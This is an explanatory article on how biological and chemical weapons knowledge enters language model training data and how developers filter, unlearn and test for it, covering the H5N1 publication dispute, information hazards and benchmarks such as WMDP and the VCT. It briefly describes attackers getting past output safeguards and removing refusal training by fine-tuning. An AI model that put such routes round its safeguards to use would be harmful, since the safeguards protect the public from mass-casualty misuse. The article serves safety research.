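# Biological and chemical weapons information in language model training data

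## What training data is and what counts as dangerous knowledge

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns from a very large collection of writing, its training corpus, most of which developers gather from the public web. Some of that writing is relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and a model that has learned from it may be able to help someone who wants to make one. Researchers, companies and governments have studied that possibility for several years, and their work raises three questions whose answers depend on how a model acquires its knowledge: why the corpus contains this material, whether developers can remove it from the corpus or the finished model without making the model less useful to biologists and chemists, and why these weapons became the standard example of language model misuse.

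### From web pages to a corpus

The companies behind the best-known models publish little about their corpora, so the clearest account comes from developers who publish everything. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, describes each step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. (For scale, the November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages.) Filters for spam, adult content, very short or garbled text and languages other than English cut the total by about 85%. Of the documents left, 67% were surplus exact copies. Removing these and near-copies left 9.7 billion documents.

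The team also added about 100 million academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics papers and a copy of Wikipedia. It then drew the final training mix from this material, favouring some topics and better-written pages. The mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic documents 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister site for textbooks together supplied 0.04%. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents another fully open training run, which used a similar but smaller mix of 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its builders combined collections that others had already cleaned, and they did not remove the duplicate pages that two of those collections shared.

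The public record is thinner for commercial models. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, academic and patent repositories, government and legal sites, source code, and synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI states that it filtered the material for quality and safety, but the summary names only kinds of website. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 such summaries and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had said which specific sites it crawled. The software developer Simon Willison similarly complained that the data documentation for Inkling, a Thinking Machines Lab model trained on 45 trillion tokens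 of text, images, audio and video, contains almost nothing of interest. Outsiders therefore know what sort of text goes into a leading model, but they usually cannot check whether it included a given document.

### How prediction puts knowledge into the weights

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A training program feeds the model passages from the corpus, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows.

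Suppose the passage is a recipe that says to boil an egg for ten minutes. A model that gives "ten" a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, while one that gives it 0.8 incurs a penalty of about 0.2. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine the model's output for any input. The program repeats this adjustment across the whole corpus, which for a large model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a large group of experts.

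This procedure makes a tiny change to a great many of the model's weights but does not save the recipe itself. The next recipe that gives the same time for an egg pushes those weights in the same direction. Saying that a model "knows" how long an egg takes means that its weights make the right answer probable across many wordings of the question.

A language model is too small to store all the documents it was trained on. *Olmo 3* describes a collection of cleaned web text totaling 36.5 trillion bytes. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 billion bytes at two bytes each. The team trained on only a little more than half of the web text, but that is still about 300 bytes of text for every byte of model. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, mostly ones that occurred many times in training, but they retain only patterns from most of the text.

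Training encodes frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly, according to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), and the rare ones are harder to retrieve. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its pretraining data, found that a model learned some facts and lost others throughout training, and that it learned the largest share near the end. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the ability to recall a fact and the ability to recognize it emerge at different points in training, in the same order across several model families. Multiple-choice and written-answer tests can therefore give different estimates of what a model knows.

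### Why deleting a document seldom deletes a fact

The instruction to boil an egg for ten minutes appears on thousands of recipe sites, as well as in scanned cookbooks, parenting forums, school lessons about proteins and threads about why yolks turn grey. A developer who deletes one recipe from the corpus changes almost nothing. Removing exact copies does not help much either, because the other pages word the instruction differently.

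A more determined developer might remove every page that states the right boiling time for an egg. The remaining pages would still show that six minutes gives a runny yolk and fifteen a rubbery one, and a model could estimate the right time fairly well from those. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a paper on the limits of making models forget, describes such information as latent in the training data, meaning that it can surface in the model's output even if no single document contains it.

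Some facts appear in so few places that a model may not learn them. If a village baker has described the quirks of a particular old oven on only one web page, removing that page will almost certainly keep the knowledge out of the model, which may fail to learn it even if the page stays. Weapons-related knowledge could be this rare or much more widely repeated, and the proportion of each matters a great deal to data filtering, the removal of chosen material from a corpus before training. Background science is often repeated so widely that removing a few documents leaves it in the corpus. A specialised result that appears in a handful of papers is easier to remove.

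### Text, knowledge and output

The text in the corpus, the knowledge in the model, and the model's output are different things, though public discussion often conflates them. A page in the corpus may leave no usable trace in the weights. A model can also derive a fact that no page states, and a fact can be encoded in the weights without appearing in the output when a user asks for it.

That last case sometimes comes from weak encoding. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* uses "latent knowledge" for facts that a model does not reliably give as its single most probable answer, but does give when researchers let it answer many times with some randomness. (The earlier use of "latent" concerned the data.) One wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

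More often, in the case of weapons, the model does not answer because its developer trained it not to. After pretraining, a model simply continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text, often with human ratings of its replies. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests. It changes the weights, but mainly affects how the model responds. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning was a slow way to add new facts, and one suggesting that it may mainly teach a model to use what it already learned in pretraining. By the same logic, a few thousand examples of refusal are unlikely to erase what a model learned from trillions of tokens.

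Output screening uses a separate program, called a classifier, to check the user's request and the model's reply and block those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that refusal training and output screening protect against dangerous outputs but do not change the knowledge in the underlying model. To find out how much Claude, a large language model (LLM), could help with planning a biological weapon, Anthropic gave participants in a controlled trial a version with the safeguards removed, as it explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). This test relies on the knowledge still being in the model, because removing the safeguards would make no difference if they had erased it.

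Safeguards on output also fail sometimes. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that skilled attackers could get past them about half the time when given ten attempts, although the defences had improved during the year. This is one reason for interest in methods that act earlier, either by filtering the corpus or by unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on data, weights and output because each can fail in a different way.

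### What makes knowledge dangerous

Governments and AI companies usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN, because all of them can cause mass casualties. The science behind chemical and biological weapons is also used in medicine, farming and industry. Knowledge that can serve both legitimate work and harm is called dual-use. Anthropic gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen.

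"Dangerous knowledge" is hard to define because weapons depend on ordinary science. A rule that covered everything a weapon-maker might need would include most of an undergraduate degree. Limiting the rule to explicit discussion of weapons would miss that science and still include a good deal of history and journalism. Anthropic, which has tried to confine virology to a removable part of a model, acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

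A more practical test is what the knowledge lets people do. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the best easy alternative, which in most studies is internet search. By this measure, a fact that anyone can find in two minutes adds little, however grim its subject. A model might also give real uplift without containing any secret information. Anthropic argues that a good enough model could sort through the internet's contradictory and misleading information and help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process, which a website cannot do. If that is right, searching the corpus for forbidden documents is not enough to determine how dangerous a model is. Only trials with people can show whether the help is real, and they are harder to run than quizzes.

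### Open-weight models

A model's weights are numerical parameters that help determine its output, according to the NTIA, a US government agency. Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed-weight model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it.

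Releasing a model's weights openly offers privacy, wider access and more scope for independent research, which is limited when outsiders can't examine the model's internals. But it removes most of the safeguards that act on output. Screening works only when requests pass through the developer's systems, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning. The research group EleutherAI warns in *Deep Ignorance* that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can remove it by accident. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

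EleutherAI reasons that a model whose weights contain no dangerous knowledge would be of little help to an attacker, even if it never refused a request. This argument has become stronger as open-weight models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* update of November 2025 put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, and by August 2026, as AIAL noted, the press was describing some Chinese open-weight models as level with American ones.

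Filtering dangerous texts out of the training data is not a perfect safeguard either, because fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as remove refusals. Someone with the missing texts and enough skill and computing power can try to train the model on them. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, and does not expect that resistance to hold against an attacker with unlimited good data.

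## Why weapons-related material is in training corpora

Developers can collect weapons-related text without looking for it, because some of the public writing they gather covers biology and chemistry that a weapon-maker could use. People published this writing for other reasons, often long before anyone trained a language model.

### Why the material is public

Scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, find mistakes and build on it. A paper on how a virus enters cells is useful to vaccine designers partly because it explains how the experiment was done. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tests which biology questions models refuse to answer, puts the resulting open literature at tens of millions of biomedical articles. Marshall and colleagues believe that only a tiny fraction of this knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, but they illustrate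 the proportion with a diagram and do not calculate it.

Chemistry has a similar literature, as well as a lot of safety writing, because factories that handle toxic substances have to tell workers how those substances can harm them. Public-health agencies describe dangerous diseases so that doctors will recognise them. A treaty that bans a weapon has to define it, and the meetings and inspections that follow produce more reports. Historians and journalists write about past weapons programmes and attacks. Sceptical writing adds to this material too. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the record of state programmes and terrorist plots to argue that biological weapons are hard to make. People also discuss all of this online, and Anthropic lists online discussions, scientific papers and books among the sources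 from which its models learn about virology.

Developers also have reason to want the scientific part of this material because it makes models better at science. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a biology corpus built for pretraining. After further training on a mix that included this corpus, a model's average score on tasks about small molecules rose from 0.22 to 0.51. The mix also contained general scientific and web text, so the new corpus may not account for all of the gain. Still, a company that hopes to sell its model to drug researchers has little reason to leave biology out.

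Some relevant information never reaches the public web. The Bulletin article notes that licences, commercial secrecy, ethics and security restrict access to biological data. A corpus therefore over-represents what people were willing to publish and able to write down.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, scientists had a rare public argument about whether to publish in full two studies of how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. A Dutch team had submitted one to *Science*, and a Japanese-American team had submitted the other to *Nature*. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Health officials wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic, but the research might also have helped someone cause one deliberately.

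The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December 2011 it advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was unanimous, according to the official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

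Michael Osterholm, a board member, told CIDRAP News that this was the first such recommendation he knew of in the life sciences (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*). In 2005 the board considered opposing publication of the details of how scientists recreated the 1918 pandemic flu virus, but decided not to.

The advice conflicted with the old norm of open publication. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* explains that publishing methods lets other scientists try to replicate the results. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem, and that a list of approved readers would probably leave those people out (Zimmer 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor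 Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the journals' editors took the board's worry seriously, but before committing themselves they wanted the government to explain how genuine researchers would get the missing details.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. The group preferred full publication. They concluded that no practical system existed for sending the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. They also doubted that the redactions would work, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

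The board looked at revised versions in March and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised text would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought one of the papers could be misused almost immediately. Kenneth Berns, another member, explained the change more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths*, writing that the government could not make redaction work and that no agency was willing to run it. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May 2012.

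The board said that scientists should communicate research freely unless others could directly misuse it to cause serious harm soon, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. It also asked the government to build a secure way of sharing sensitive results with people who needed them. Under a rule like this, most dual-use biology appears in the open literature, where a crawler or an academic archive can collect it. Only the developer is then left to withhold it from a language model, and the developer has far more papers to judge than a journal editor and much less time for each.

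### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, which can also do harm.

Several of the hazard types in the paper are relevant to training data. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. For example, learning that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will succeed in building another. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many options and do not know which would work, so identifying the promising ones saves them a long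 search.

Removing documents from a corpus should work best against data hazards, because precise details tend to appear in fewer places than general ideas. Attention hazards are different, because an answer made entirely of public facts could still be harmful if it picked out the few that mattered. The argument that the information is already on the internet is therefore weaker than it sounds, although the claim is often true. The Bulletin article estimates that anyone with above-average search skills can find much, if not all, of the relevant information.

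Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. His paper catalogues possible harms but does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. It therefore provides terms for discussing what to publish or filter, but does not settle any particular case.

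### How much has been counted

The most direct figures come from *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study in which EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered a corpus and trained models on what remained. The filter first flagged every document that contained enough words from a list of biological terms. It flagged 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining and 9.36% of those in the final training phase, which favoured instructional and specialised text. A trained classifier then cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the final phase, leaving 4.96% of that phase's documents to be removed.

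Most of the text that the filter removed from that final phase came from a database of academic papers and from general web pages. The papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. The web pages it removed correctly were often scientific articles, while those it removed by mistake often discussed COVID-19.

The team printed a few randomly chosen examples of documents that the filter still removed after the second check. They include abstracts on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, a news item about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but the team, which had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, acknowledges that the rate of false alarms is probably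 high.

A word list flags documents by topic, so the 8% or so that it flags are not all dangerous. Vaccine trials and hospital leaflets can use the same vocabulary as a page that would really help an attacker, and they are far more common. For comparison, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) sorted three open web corpora by subject and found that medical text made up less than 10% of each. The corpora and methods differ, so the comparison is only rough, but a filter that flags 8% of documents catches about as much text as all the medical writing in a typical web corpus.

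The classifier also doesn't measure danger directly. The team trained it to recognise proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous but tends to accompany the dangerous kind, so even a perfect version would measure only how much proxy text the corpus contained. Marshall and colleagues make the distinction explicit by sorting biology questions into three sets: a narrow set with catastrophic potential, dual-use research suitable for vetted scientists, and biology that models should always discuss. The last set deliberately includes general or widely known information about alarming subjects, much of which a word list would flag.

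Researchers have also checked how often text flagged as harmful is actually harmful, though for all kinds of harmful text, not only text about weapons. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to score documents from the corpus behind Olmo 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and it rated 4.7% of them as harmful, including 1.0% in the most severe category. When a stronger model re-rated 975 documents from that category, it rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as harmless. Typical false alarms included spam, source code and safety sheets for industrial chemicals.

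If that sample is representative, confirmed severe documents from the top category make up about 0.03% of the corpus. The team re-rated only text that the classifier had scored as harmful, so it could not estimate how much harmful text the classifier had missed.

Chemical weapons have had less attention. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports a search of the main training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model, using a hand-made list of substances linked to chemical warfare. About 3 million English documents mentioned at least one of them. The paper's figures for indexing time and speed imply that the English web text contains roughly 5 billion documents, so the share is under one in a thousand.

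The highest counts were for ordinary, widely known chemicals, and most mentions would have nothing to do with making weapons. Some rarer terms more closely connected to weapons also appeared in other languages, so searching only English text gives an incomplete count.

These results range from less than 0.1% to more than 9%, mainly because the researchers counted different things. A long list of common biological words will flag far more documents than a short list of specific substances, and neither total measures the amount of dangerous text.

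### The aggregation problem

All of these methods judge one document at a time, so they miss harm that comes from combining documents. Bostrom mentions a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. If the first fact appeared in an old magazine interview and the second in a holiday post, neither page would be dangerous on its own, and a filter that judged them separately would rightly keep both.

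The aggregation problem is that pieces of information that are harmless alone may be dangerous in combination, even if no single document is. Participants in the Geneva meeting faced a version of this problem when they concluded that experts could reconstruct whatever the journals cut.

Language models can sometimes piece together a fact during training from hints in separate documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. No example named the city, and one distance was not enough to locate it. The model could still state that the city was Paris and answer other questions on that basis, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The researchers chose the task because it resembles censoring a corpus, where a fact is removed but hints remain scattered through other documents.

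*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot that speaks German. When they then prompted the model as that chatbot, it replied in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the reverse inference, from examples of behaviour to the invented chatbot that would produce them. OpenAI's GPT-4o made this inference for some behaviours but not all, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of making it.

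The experiments show that the problem is real, but their tasks were much easier than piecing together weapons knowledge from a real corpus would be. Every document in the Paris experiment was a clean clue to the same simple fact. In a real corpus, the clues would be rare, sometimes wrong, and scattered among trillions of unrelated words. A weapon also requires a long series of correct steps. These studies don't show whether a model can assemble hazardous knowledge under such conditions. They also used models from 2024 or earlier, and the gap between GPT-4o and its smaller version suggests that stronger models may be better at combining clues.

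A text corpus can contain only part of the knowledge a weapon-maker needs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that skill in handling living organisms is a greater barrier than getting the materials, because organisms behave unpredictably and people learn to manage them by trial and error. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that it is hard to put into words.

Aggregation makes it difficult for a developer to decide how much a filter should remove. Even if the filter removed a large amount of ordinary biology, the developer could not show that it had found all the scattered clues.

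### What remains unknown

These counts all come from open corpora, and outsiders cannot make similar counts for the training data of the leading commercial models. Commercial corpora may contain more weapons-related text than the open ones, because they are larger and can include licensed or private collections. They may contain less if the companies filter well.

Computing power is not the main obstacle to finding out what a training corpus contains. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* reports building a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens with less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar index for FineWeb, another large open corpus, and calls for training data that outsiders can search and audit.

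A fully open audit would create its own hazard, however. EleutherAI released its models and code but withheld the documents its filter had removed as a precaution, so other researchers cannot check how many were dangerous. Most are surely harmless, but a collection of text selected for its closeness to biological weapons is a good example of what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard.

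## Written tests of what models know

A test of weapons knowledge can create the same hazard as the documents that EleutherAI withheld, because good questions show readers which facts matter. Researchers still need such tests because nobody can yet identify all of a model's knowledge by inspecting its weights. They usually ask about proxy knowledge instead, which is safer to publish.

### Proxy questions and the WMDP benchmark

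Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known test of this sort in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and the team released them with an unlearning method.

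WMDP's writers began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help. They also sorted knowledge by how hazardous it is. A model should keep general science, such as what mitochondria do in a cell, while actual instructions for a weapon were too dangerous to include. WMDP asks about knowledge between these two levels, which leads up to the hazardous kind, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The answers can help show whether a model has hazardous knowledge without the test asking for it directly.

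The paper describes 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Later researchers use a smaller set. An updated version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports 3,668 questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, lists 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

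Before release, the team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those parts. The team also took legal advice on whether publication would break US export controls.

This process removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is the main evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones. It is fairly limited because both sets came from the same project and used the same format, so a model that was good at guessing on one set would probably be good at guessing on the other.

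According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

The questions were published because private tests prevent outsiders from studying the problem. But published questions can end up in the next training corpus, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Private tests avoid this, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of them.

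### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mostly tests theory, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, covers problems that arise in the laboratory. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs it, the VCT has 322 questions on practical virology, some of which include images. The test targets methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Its writers tried to choose questions that people could not answer by searching the internet.

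Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If *S*ᵢ is the set of true statements for question *i*, and *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set that the model selects, its accuracy over *N* questions is:

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ]

The term in bold is 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit. Someone who flipped a coin for every statement would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000.

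The expert baseline comes from 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with internet access. Götting and colleagues found that the leading model at the time outscored 94% of them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports tests of 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

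The strict scoring makes experts look worse than they are and magnifies differences between test-takers. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get a six-statement question entirely right about 26% of the time. At 90% per statement, the figure doubles to 53%. A model that scores twice as high as a virologist may therefore be only moderately more reliable on any one statement.

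### Scores in late 2026

Models have since outscored every expert in the original baseline. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test, higher than any virologist who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 55.8%, even though it refused some questions.

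SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a higher score, 67.4%, but does not state the answer format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) records that developers have also used a version with only one correct choice per question, so the Grok score may not be comparable with the others.

Open-weight models have reached similar levels. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on the 107 questions that need no images in a July 2026 revision of the VCT. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

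WMDP is now close to saturation, the point where leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Human experts score about 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 78% and 86% on the biology part. Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% and its predecessor 90.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce on a test of 1,273 questions.

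SecureBio has also built harder or more specialised written tests. World Class Biology tests rare expert knowledge through free-form answers, which graders mark against a list of required points and serious errors. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods and uses the same scoring as the VCT.

| Test | Questions | Human experts | Model score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
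| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | about 60% | 90.0% (Grok 4.6) | SpaceXAI |
| VCT, original | 322 | 22.1% | 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
| VCT, 2026 revision, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Reflection AI |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | Reflection AI |
| World Class Biology | 96 | below 14% | 53.2% (pre-release GPT-5.5) | SecureBio |

Refusals make many of these scores harder to interpret. OpenAI has a private set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and uses an expert score of 80% as a warning threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right. The 90% is an upper bound, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly.

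Leaving out refused questions makes models' scores hard to compare, because each model is then scored on a different set of questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, so its accuracy on the rest is a poor guide to how it would have done on the whole set. Testing a version without refusal training better measures what information is in the weights, but for a closed model, usually only the developer can do that.

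### The longest-answer shortcut

EleutherAI found a more basic flaw in the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The likely cause, also seen in school exams, is that a careful writer adds qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true but has no reason to add them to the wrong ones. If a question about boiling an egg offers "one minute", "an hour", "overnight" and "about ten minutes for a firm yolk, or less for a small egg", a person who has never cooked can guess that the last is right.

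The shortcut changes what a score means. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*. Its score *s* is then:

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

If a model scores 60% and guesses correctly 25% of the time when it doesn't know the answer, it knows 47% of the answers. If its guesses are correct 46% of the time, it knows only 26%. Real models do not divide cleanly into knowing and guessing, but the calculation shows how much the same score could overstate a model's knowledge. It also applies to human experts, since they too can notice which answer is longest.

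The shortcut was a serious problem for EleutherAI, which wanted to know whether filtering the training corpus had removed knowledge from its models. It trained the models only until they reached about 50% on the public biology questions, four points above what the shortcut alone would score, so a filter could have removed nearly all the relevant knowledge and hardly changed the result.

In one of two repairs, the team showed three other language models only the answer choices and removed every question that all three still got right. That left 868 of the 1,273 questions. If the models had been guessing at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions, so most of the 405 removed must have contained some kind of clue. Some may still have been good questions, because a model with knowledge of the subject can sometimes identify a true statement without seeing the question.

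The other repair hides the choices from the model. The model sees the question, and a program calculates how probable the model finds each answer separately. It uses perplexity, which for an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

A lower value means that the model assigns the text a higher probability, and the answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* keeps the method from favouring short answers, because each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. The team also had to drop questions that make sense only when all the choices are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076 questions.

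This second version is harder because the model cannot compare the answers and eliminate weak ones. The model still does not have to write its own answer, so the test may not distinguish recalling a fact from recognising it.

Even the repaired tests have weaknesses. When EleutherAI trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from the false text to exploit remaining patterns in the questions. A small rise on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful.

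### Epoch AI's review of developers' tests

In a June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg examined biological risk testing by eight developers. They found no published information on whether four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for these risks. The Grok card shows that xAI, now SpaceXAI, has since begun to publish results.

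The public tests that developers used most were WMDP, the VCT and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the non-profit FutureHouse. Scores were already near the ceiling on all of them except the VCT. Ho and Berg also considered the VCT the most informative, since many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI writes in its GPT-6 Astra card that two of the four private tests it uses to judge how much a model could help novices may also be saturated, and that it may retire them.

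Developers disclosed much less about their private tests. For example, Anthropic compared people using Claude Opus 4 with people using only the internet, who scored 25%, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That improvement would mean a score of 125%, and the company did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some details would help attackers, but this can hardly explain why the company left out the range of possible scores. They also point out that companies have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result would require costly safeguards.

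McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a standard called STREAM for reporting these tests. A later comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to model reports from spring 2025. No test in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19 criteria, even counting those it met only in part. The highest count for any test in the Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23. These numbers measure disclosure, and a test could be well designed even if the developer said little about it. Some later reports disclose more. Reflection AI's, for instance, gives its scoring formula, the number of runs and the limits of each biology test.

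Ho and Berg identify two objections from sceptics that written tests barely address, and better reporting would not change that. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. The second is that making a virus requires well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

The review does not treat either objection, about laboratory skill or about equipment, as decisive. Virologists do not seem to rate physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. The review concludes that the tests provide no strong evidence that models can enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but make the risk plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. That conclusion still seems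 reasonable in late 2026. Scores have risen a long way since the review, but higher scores on the same kind of test do not answer either objection.

### Fewer tests for chemistry

There are far fewer public tests of chemical knowledge than of biological knowledge. The Grok 4.6 card reports six tests of biological knowledge or skill, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, but only one for chemistry, the chemical part of WMDP. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses them as indicators of combined biological and chemical risk. The published written tests behind GPT-6 Astra's "High" rating in that combined category are therefore all about biology.

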